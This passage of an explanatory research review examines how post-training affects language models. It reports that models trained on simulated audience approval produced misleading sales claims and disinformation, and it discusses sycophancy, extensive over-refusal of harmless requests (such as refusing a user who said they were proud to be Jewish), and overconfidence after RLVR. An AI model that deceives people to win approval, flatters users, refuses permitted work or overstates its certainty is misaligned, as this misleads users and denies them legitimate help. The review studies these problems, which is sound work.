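| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

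The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, which is still a large change. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 39.6 percent, but that is only about four more pitches out of 1,024, and its sales hardly increased.

The abstract also combines figures from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the model with that gain had a 5.7 percent rise.

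El and Zou's results with a second simulated audience limit the conclusion further. When they described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The trained models still won more often, so they didn't need more disinformation to win over that audience. Llama's social media posts in the table likewise became both more popular and more accurate.

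### Where the sycophancy starts

Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human preferences, and some direct evidence supports this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

But much of the sycophancy may already be present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Separate tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

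Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after it. SmolLM3's sycophancy on the advice test rose from 41.2 percent after pre-training to 76.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 74.2 percent after preference training.

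This is good evidence against treating preference training as the sole or usual cause, but it doesn't rule out user approval as a cause. Yang and colleagues studied published datasets, not thumbs ratings from a live product where there is pressure to keep users happy. Much of the SFT data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have copied its effects. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones on a measure of the models' internal activity.

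### What approval gets right

User approval contains information about quality. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, and that people gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. A developer who ignored these signals would miss many failures.

Agreeing with the user isn't always a failure, since the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a sycophancy test that labels each of the user's claims as valid or invalid, so that a model doesn't lose points for agreeing with a valid one.

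Simulated audiences may exaggerate the problem. A language model playing a customer may favor text written in its own style, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge to penalize a fabrication. In their one comparison with people, however, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. That comparison didn't test whether anyone noticed false claims, and the political persuasion experiments suggest that people often miss them.

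Personal advice is a harder case because there is often no answer to look up. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationship support was also among the uses where Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions gained the most hearts. Approval may therefore influence training particularly strongly in conversations where it is a poor measure of whether the advice was good.

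## Refusal training, reasoning and over-refusal

Safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. It may also make them worse at mathematics and science problems unrelated to safety, and they may start to refuse harmless requests. The first problem seems to come mostly from flaws in the training data. The second also comes partly from the data, but some of it is a trade-off that better data can't remove.

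### A safety tax on reasoning

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. All three were built from the same chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, but differed in their reasoning training.

The safety training was five passes of SFT over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning before the refusal is a long explanation of why the request is a problem.

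The first number in each cell below is accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. The second is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Version | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 40.40 / 16.70 | 40.40 / 16.70 | 40.40 / 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 58.59 / 60.40 | 55.56 / 50.70 | 49.49 / 29.50 |
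| After DirectRefusal | 35.35 / 0.80 | 40.40 / 6.30 | 34.85 / 1.20 |
| After SafeChain | 51.52 / 30.80 | 54.55 / 42.10 | 41.41 / 30.50 |

Reasoning training had made all three models less safe. Safety training with DirectRefusal made them safer than they had been before reasoning training, but it lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points for the DeepSeek and LIMO models and about 23 for s1.1. No model then scored higher on GPQA than the chat model it came from, so safety training had removed the entire gain from reasoning training on that test. In mathematics, s1.1 fell from 91.6 to 48.8 percent on MATH500 and from 40.0 to 13.3 percent on the harder AIME24. Its average loss over the three tests was 31 points.

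SafeChain did less damage but also restored less safety. The DeepSeek model lost one point, which is two questions out of 198. The LIMO model lost 8 points and became no safer after the safety training, so a trade-off can't explain its loss.

Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only when safety training comes last and is done on its own. Nothing in that final stage rewards the model for staying good at mathematics. They used only SFT and warn that reinforcement learning might give different results. DeepSeek's account of its R1 model, which they quote, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that trained the model for harmlessness and reasoning at the same time.

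### Refusals in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did so little harm to DeepSeek-32B because its examples came from another DeepSeek model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a remedy on the same idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, DGR, aims to reduce distribution shift. Before safety training, they ask the model to restate the reasoning and answer in each training example in its own words. They keep the original if the restatement exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. They then train the model as usual.

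They tested it on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3 percent of the prompts in three safety tests.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
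| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 points lost. A 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original examples, but only to 60.1 with the rewritten ones. Rewriting also made this model slightly less safe, mainly on prompts designed to trick it, where safety fell from 91.6 to 82.0 percent.

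The benefit of rewriting varies a lot between datasets, which suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence of reasoning 1,000 times, and R1-ACT uses the same three steps in every example. Rewriting makes such examples more varied as well as more familiar to the model. It helped least with STAR-1, whose examples reason from written safety policies and were probably less repetitive to begin with.

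Xie and colleagues also measured how the loss grows with distance. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent, and the model's answers to mathematics problems looked less and less like those it had given before. When they kept 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent and the answers became more similar again. (Training on 600 original examples apparently gave 16.4 percent in one experiment and 29.0 in the other, so the exact numbers are rough.)

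Some of this correlation would appear whatever made the model less accurate, because the original model usually solved these problems and wrong answers look different from its correct ones. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because the researchers altered the examples themselves and accuracy changed as a result.

In one run, average reasoning did not fall. The researchers trained the model on rewritten examples using QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Reasoning rose from 57.8 to 59.2 percent and safety from 38.3 to 98.7 percent. A second QLoRA run, on the original examples, did not change the safety scores, so it seems to have taught the model almost nothing.

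### Reinforcement learning with graded safety

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generated itself, which avoids much of the distribution shift without any rewriting. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *SAVeR²* to make reasoning models safer. GPT-4o graded each response on whether the reasoning considered the safety of the request, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer was useful. The training also included mathematics and coding problems and removed the part of each safety update that would have harmed reasoning.

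The researchers call all of these rewards verifiable. The term fits the mathematics and coding problems, but using a language model to classify answers as safe or unsafe is much more error-prone than checking a calculation.

The table shows averages over eight safety measures and five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, for three sizes of DeepSeek model.

| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
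|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.98 | 82.66 | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 44.03 | 92.80 | 65.50 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 60.80 | 94.28 | 73.35 | 73.84 |

The published safety average for the untrained 14-billion-parameter model is 65.80, but its eight scores average 60.80. Some losses don't show in the averages, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's 6-point drop on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The same method lowered the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1's score on a broad knowledge test from 86.6 to 85.3 percent.

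It is hard to say which part of the training protects reasoning. Leaving out the mathematics and coding problems lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the correction to the safety updates lowered them by 2.5 and 1.2. These drops are small compared with the 43 points that s1.1-32B lost on MATH-500.

The starting model evidently matters too. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training on STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's general ability by only 4 points. Training on the same dataset had lowered the reasoning score of Xie and colleagues' model by 17 points, although the tests were different.

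The QLoRA run and the 14-billion-parameter SAVeR² model both became far safer with no average loss. The large losses in *Safety Tax* therefore seem to result less from a trade-off than from a final training stage that contained only narrow, repetitive examples.

Some of the measured loss in reasoning may be over-refusal. Xie and colleagues attribute the low similarity between their models' old and new answers to mathematics problems to the models' tendency to repeat stock safety sentences. A model that replies to an equation with "I should not answer this question" scores zero on it, even if it could have solved it.

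### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Over-refusal tests use prompts that a model should answer but might refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Ordinary prompts make poor tests because models rarely refuse them.

XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, has 250 handwritten prompts, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. By 2024 the best models answered nearly all of them, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the prompt writing for *OR-Bench*. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then turned each into five milder requests that might still trigger a refusal. A panel of three other models voted on which were harmless. When the panel rejected a request, an unmoderated model answered it, and the request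 could still be included if the panel found the answer safe.

This produced 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of them, each refused by at least three leading models, form a hard set, and a separate 600 harmful prompts test whether a model is just answering everything. The hard set exaggerates how often models refuse in normal use because its prompts were chosen for being refused.

Whether a prompt is harmless is also a matter of judgment. One prompt in the benchmark asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area, safely and legally, for a demonstration, and many reasonable people would hesitate over it.

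### The refusal curve

A graph can show the share of harmless requests a model refuses on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests it refuses on the vertical axis. A perfect model would be in the top left corner, one that refuses everything in the top right, and one that refuses nothing in the bottom left.

Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses whenever the score is above a threshold t. Suppose also that scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve centered on 0, and scores for harmful ones a bell curve of the same width centered on d. Measured in standard deviations,

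$$P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmful}) = \Phi(d-t), \qquad P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless}) = \Phi(-t),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The distance d measures discrimination, or how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart.

| Threshold | Harmless refused | Harmful refused, d = 2 | Harmful refused, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
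| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 99.9% |

Moving down the table lowers the threshold, which moves a model along a single curve where it catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Going from d = 2 to d = 3 shifts the whole curve toward the top left, so the model catches more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The curve also bends, so lowering the threshold further adds less safety and more over-refusal. With d = 2, the first step down raises safety by 34 points and over-refusal by 14, while the second raises safety by 14 points and over-refusal by 34.

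Some changes to a model raise or lower its refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, although real models have no single setting that controls both. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 57 percent of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. The January 2024 version refused 13 percent of them, but it refused only 62 percent of the harmful prompts. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling the newer version to be helpful and safe, it refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and about 55 points more of the harmless ones. The same system prompt produced a much better tradeoff in Mistral Large, which refused about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and about 10 points more of the harmless ones.

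Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Cui and colleagues concluded that most models trade more over-refusal for greater safety.

A newer audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), found no such relationship. Across 21 open models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones was −0.03. It would have been strongly negative if all the models were on the same tradeoff curve. The results for five of the models on OR-Bench prompts explain the lack of correlation.

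| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen is nearly as good as Llama and DeepSeek at what each does best, although those two models on their own look like two ends of a trade-off. Airavata, a model for Hindi, is bad at both. Llama refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, presumably because the mention of religion resembled the hateful prompts in its training. It failed to tell a harmless message from a hateful one, and a stricter threshold wouldn't have made it useful.

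The two studies also measure safety differently, which probably explains part of their disagreement. Cui and colleagues count refusals, while Al Hasan and Biswas count unsafe content, so a model that answers a harmful prompt harmlessly passes only the second test. The mix of models also matters, since a sample with both very good and very bad models won't fall along one curve.

### What the refusal examples leave out

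Comparing versions of one model is more informative than comparing models from different developers. Xie and colleagues found that training on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised their model's safety average from 38 to 89 percent. It also made the model refuse about half of XSTest's harmless prompts, all of which it had previously answered. Over-refusal was about the same with 1,000 examples.

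The R1-ACT dataset also teaches the model to recognize harmless requests and answer them. Trained on the full set, the model answered 81 percent of the harmless prompts. Trained on ten examples that were all harmful, it answered 44 percent. A model that has only seen refusals in its safety training has no reason to learn where they should stop. (The full R1-ACT set still left the model answering 40 percent of another collection of harmful questions, so this wasn't free.)

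Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison on more methods. The table shows averages over three over-refusal tests and two safety tests.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.67% | 51.68% |
| SafeChain | 2.00% | 59.32% |
| STAR-1 | 35.00% | 94.26% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.67% | 97.05% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts | 47.67% | 98.99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 22.33% | 96.05% |

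Adding harmless prompts to the training more than halved over-refusal and lowered safety by about 3 points. The resulting version does better than STAR-1 on both measures, so better data did improve the tradeoff. But it still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as the model without this training.

The safety scores published with the earlier reasoning results match those of the version trained without harmless prompts. So the 7-billion-parameter model that kept nearly all its general ability apparently also refused almost half of these harmless requests.

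### Training on the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to judge requests, but the wording of a request is often a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 a technical question about the battery, wire and current needed to set off a firework charge from a distance, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information in blunter words, it refused.

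Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how safe the answer is, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is the product,

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview with safety advice scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the overview. Explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives also count as helpfulness, so the model can earn more reward even when it can't do what the user asked.

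The researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with the new reward, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new reward improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and kept it about the same elsewhere, with a small decline on openly malicious requests. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

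That last gain partly reflects the scoring scale, which gave a bare refusal the lowest score and gave credit for safety information. Human reviewers, who never saw OpenAI's policy, provide a better check. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

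On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the new model was about as safe and half a point more helpful. In this area, refusing every suspicious request would block a lot of ordinary biology, while answering them all would sometimes reveal a dangerous procedure.

This approach partly solves the problem of the student and the bomb-maker who ask the same question about oxidizers, since an explanation without a recipe serves the student well enough. It is less useful to a licensed fireworks technician. GPT-5 declined to give the currents and resistances and recommended the manufacturer's data sheet instead.

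### Where models stood in 2026

For plainly worded requests, over-refusal had become rare in the leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, reports results on harmful and harmless prompts in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions it receives in Anthropic's app, it responded harmlessly to 99.53 percent of the harmful prompts and refused 0.34 percent of the harmless ones. The instructions therefore traded about a third of a percentage point more over-refusal for almost 5 points more safety.

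The company wrote both sets of prompts, and a refusal rate of zero may mean that the harmless prompts had become too easy. Progress has been uneven elsewhere, and in *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take spoken requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 percent of harmless audio prompts.

Much of the over-refusal now also comes from outside the model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside its strongest public models to block risky biology and cybersecurity requests, and the figures above exclude them. When Fable 5 came out in June, the company told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to a weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, one outside tester saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity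 questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later fix. The company wrote out the permitted uses in more detail, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. The retrained classifier blocked far fewer harmless biology requests and still generally caught the dangerous ones, so it had become better at telling the two apart. For cybersecurity, Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, accepting that this would block some harmless work.

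That margin is the part of over-refusal that looks like a trade-off, because a defender and an attacker can send the same request for an exploit. Anthropic works around this by offering the same model with looser safeguards, called Mythos 5.1, to people and organizations it has vetted.

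## Rewards for correct answers, and calibration

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model credit only when an automatic check confirms its answer, regardless of how confident the model was. This seems less likely to backfire than rewarding persuasion or approval, because flattery gets no credit. But while models trained this way become more accurate on the kind of task they trained on, they often become more overconfident on other kinds. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that the training updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Their proof has a gap, and later experiments suggest that developers can improve both.

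### How to measure calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

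n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers at 95 percent confidence and 70 are right, its ECE is 0.25. If it gives another 100 at 60 percent confidence and 60 are right, the ECE for all 200 is 0.125.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a model's confidence useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

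Two other measures help with this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer has a squared error of 0.81 at 90 percent confidence and 0.25 at 50 percent.

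### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, such as 0.8 for "B" on a multiple-choice question. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the question 50 times and count how often it gives the same answer.

Post-training can change one of these much more than another. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.103 to 0.223. The ECE of stated percentages rose only from 0.521 to 0.547, because they were already very poor. (These figures cover the model's confidence in all four options, so they aren't comparable with the ones below.)

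Users normally see only the text, so stated confidence matters most to them.

### Pre-trained models start out well calibrated

The best-known early evidence that post-training can harm calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, the pre-trained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy. After post-training they matched much less closely, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The two versions did equally well on average on the exams OpenAI tried, so accuracy scores alone would not have shown the loss of calibration.

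Few developers have followed OpenAI in publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

Across the six open models on MMLU, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19. Using the chat format added about 0.03 more to ECE. The models were also more confident in an answer when the format presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence therefore reduces overconfidence without any training.

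*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pre-training produces calibration. The pre-training loss depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real text. If a model is 70 percent confident on questions where it is right 60 percent of the time, shifting some probability away from its top answers would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

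They tested this by measuring agreement among 50 sampled answers. Pre-trained models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly. In one family built on Mistral 7B, SFT, which uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, mostly preserved this calibration, while DPO made it considerably worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than SFT did but left the model overconfident.

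Step-by-step reasoning can instead make a model underconfident, when confidence is measured by how often its answers agree. On school mathematics, a pre-trained model's most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next one.

### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to answer A, which has a 60 percent chance of being right, and answer B, which has a 40 percent chance. If it gives A with probability q, its expected reward for correctness is

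$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when q is 1. Under the pre-training loss, the model would instead maximize

$$0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is highest when q is 0.6. Always giving A is the best way to get answers right. But the model's token probabilities, and the agreement among its answers, then imply complete certainty about an answer that is wrong 40 percent of the time.

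A correctness reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, nothing in the objective discourages high confidence in a wrong answer.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent, and average confidence on one of them, AIME24, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

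The reward doesn't protect variety either. Ma and colleagues state that any optimal model under this reward puts all its probability on a single answer. Their appendix proves only that any mixture of correct answers scores equally well, so a model could keep ten different correct proofs without losing reward. Training is still likely to narrow the range, since it reinforces common answers more strongly. Suppose a model writes one correct solution 40 percent of the time, another 10 percent of the time, and wrong ones otherwise. In a simple model of this training, the push toward each solution is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, or 0.4 × 0.5 for the first and 0.1 × 0.5 for the second. The common solution gets four times the push, so its lead grows. This matters mainly to someone who wants many different ideas rather than one right answer. There can also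 be a more fundamental conflict between avoiding errors and keeping variety. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss part of the valid range.

### Better on the trained task, worse elsewhere

Whether Ma and colleagues' model became worse calibrated depends on the measure. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248 for token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 for stated confidence. On AIME24, accuracy rose by 15 points and confidence by about 10, so the gap between them shrank.

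The researchers base their claim of growing overconfidence on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By the paper's formula, it cannot exceed ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident answers. In that case, the rise means those answers became more overconfident, but there could still be fewer of them.

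Two other groups also tested models on tasks unlike the training data, where the damage is clearer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B either on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, or on mathematics. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table shows stated confidence before and after ordinary RLVR.

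| Training | ECE, same kind of task | Accuracy, same kind of task | ECE, other tasks | Accuracy, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 53.3% → 53.9% |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 47.8% → 52.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 0.34 → 0.32 | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 45.4% → 43.9% |

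If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, adding ECE to accuracy gives the average stated confidence. In the first row, that sum is about 93 percent before training and 100 percent after, on both kinds of task. The model apparently learned to sound certain about everything, and its ECE fell on HotpotQA only because its accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence.

Its confidence also stopped distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, where AUROC fell from a poor 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level. Ma and colleagues saw a similar drop for stated confidence, from 0.61 to 0.53, although Wang and colleagues found that AUROC rose slightly on mathematics. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that AUROC worsened as accuracy improved under GRPO, and that a modified objective improved both.

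In one study, rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers did not clearly worsen its calibration, though it might be expected to do more harm than rewarding correct answers. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for endorsing a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 more for sounding certain. On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. Despite the paper's title, that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

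The experiment doesn't rule out that sycophancy training harms calibration, though. It used one model and a fairly short run, and the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts before training. Sahoo also measured token probabilities on ordinary test questions. A model could learn to tell users they are right without changing the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D when nobody has offered an opinion.

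### Adding confidence to the reward

The obvious remedy is to reward calibration too. Damani and colleagues do this with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

$$r = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50 percent, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

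Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability of being right. The proof requires a bounded penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, which is unbounded, a model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1 percent, compared with 0.37 and 63.0 percent for ordinary RLVR. On other tasks, it lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.21 and was slightly more accurate. The RLCR model also writes out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward seems to matter more. Without the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09. Asking the ordinary RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

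### A proof of conflict, and what it omits

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards like this one reduce accuracy because the two goals conflict. Their proof considers a single question. Let t be the model's chance of answering it correctly and c its average confidence over the answers it might give. Each answer has a confidence φ, and R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The proof makes three assumptions:

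- The model is overconfident, so c is greater than t.
- Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive.
- The calibration loss ℓ(c, t) grows as c rises further above t.

The gradient of each objective is the direction in which a small change to the model improves it. Ma and colleagues calculate the product of the two gradients, using a standard way of measuring distance between models, as

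$$\langle \nabla\text{accuracy}, \nabla\text{calibration}\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\varphi) < 0.$$

A negative product means that a step toward higher accuracy worsens calibration. The reasoning is that the step makes right answers more common, and because right answers come with more confidence, it makes an already overconfident model more confident.

But the step also raises t. The loss depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the calculation follows only the change in confidence. The full proof in the appendix does the same. If we take the squared gap (c − t)² as the loss and include both changes, the product becomes

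$$2(c-t)\;t(1-t)\,\left[1 - (\bar\varphi_{\text{right}} - \bar\varphi_{\text{wrong}})\right],$$

where the last two symbols are the average confidence in right and wrong answers. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between those averages can't exceed 1. It equals 1 only if the model is certain of every right answer and has no confidence in any wrong one, and then it isn't overconfident. As long as the model is overconfident and sometimes right, the product is positive and the conflict disappears.

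For example, suppose a model's confidence averages 0.98 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong. At 50 percent accuracy, its average confidence is 0.94, which is 0.44 above its accuracy. If accuracy rises to 60 percent and those two averages stay the same, overall confidence rises only to 0.948, and the gap shrinks to about 0.35.

The goals could still conflict despite this correction. Like the original proof, it holds the confidence of each answer fixed, whereas real training can make the model more confident in the same answer. The goals would also conflict if the developer measured accuracy once and kept that number as the target while the model improved. But the proposition doesn't show that better calibration must reduce accuracy.

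Some of the overconfidence may come from the algorithm instead. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict chance events with a reward that favors honest probabilities. Models trained with GRPO were still highly overconfident, while those trained with two other algorithms were well calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to GRPO dividing rewards by their spread within each group.

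### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

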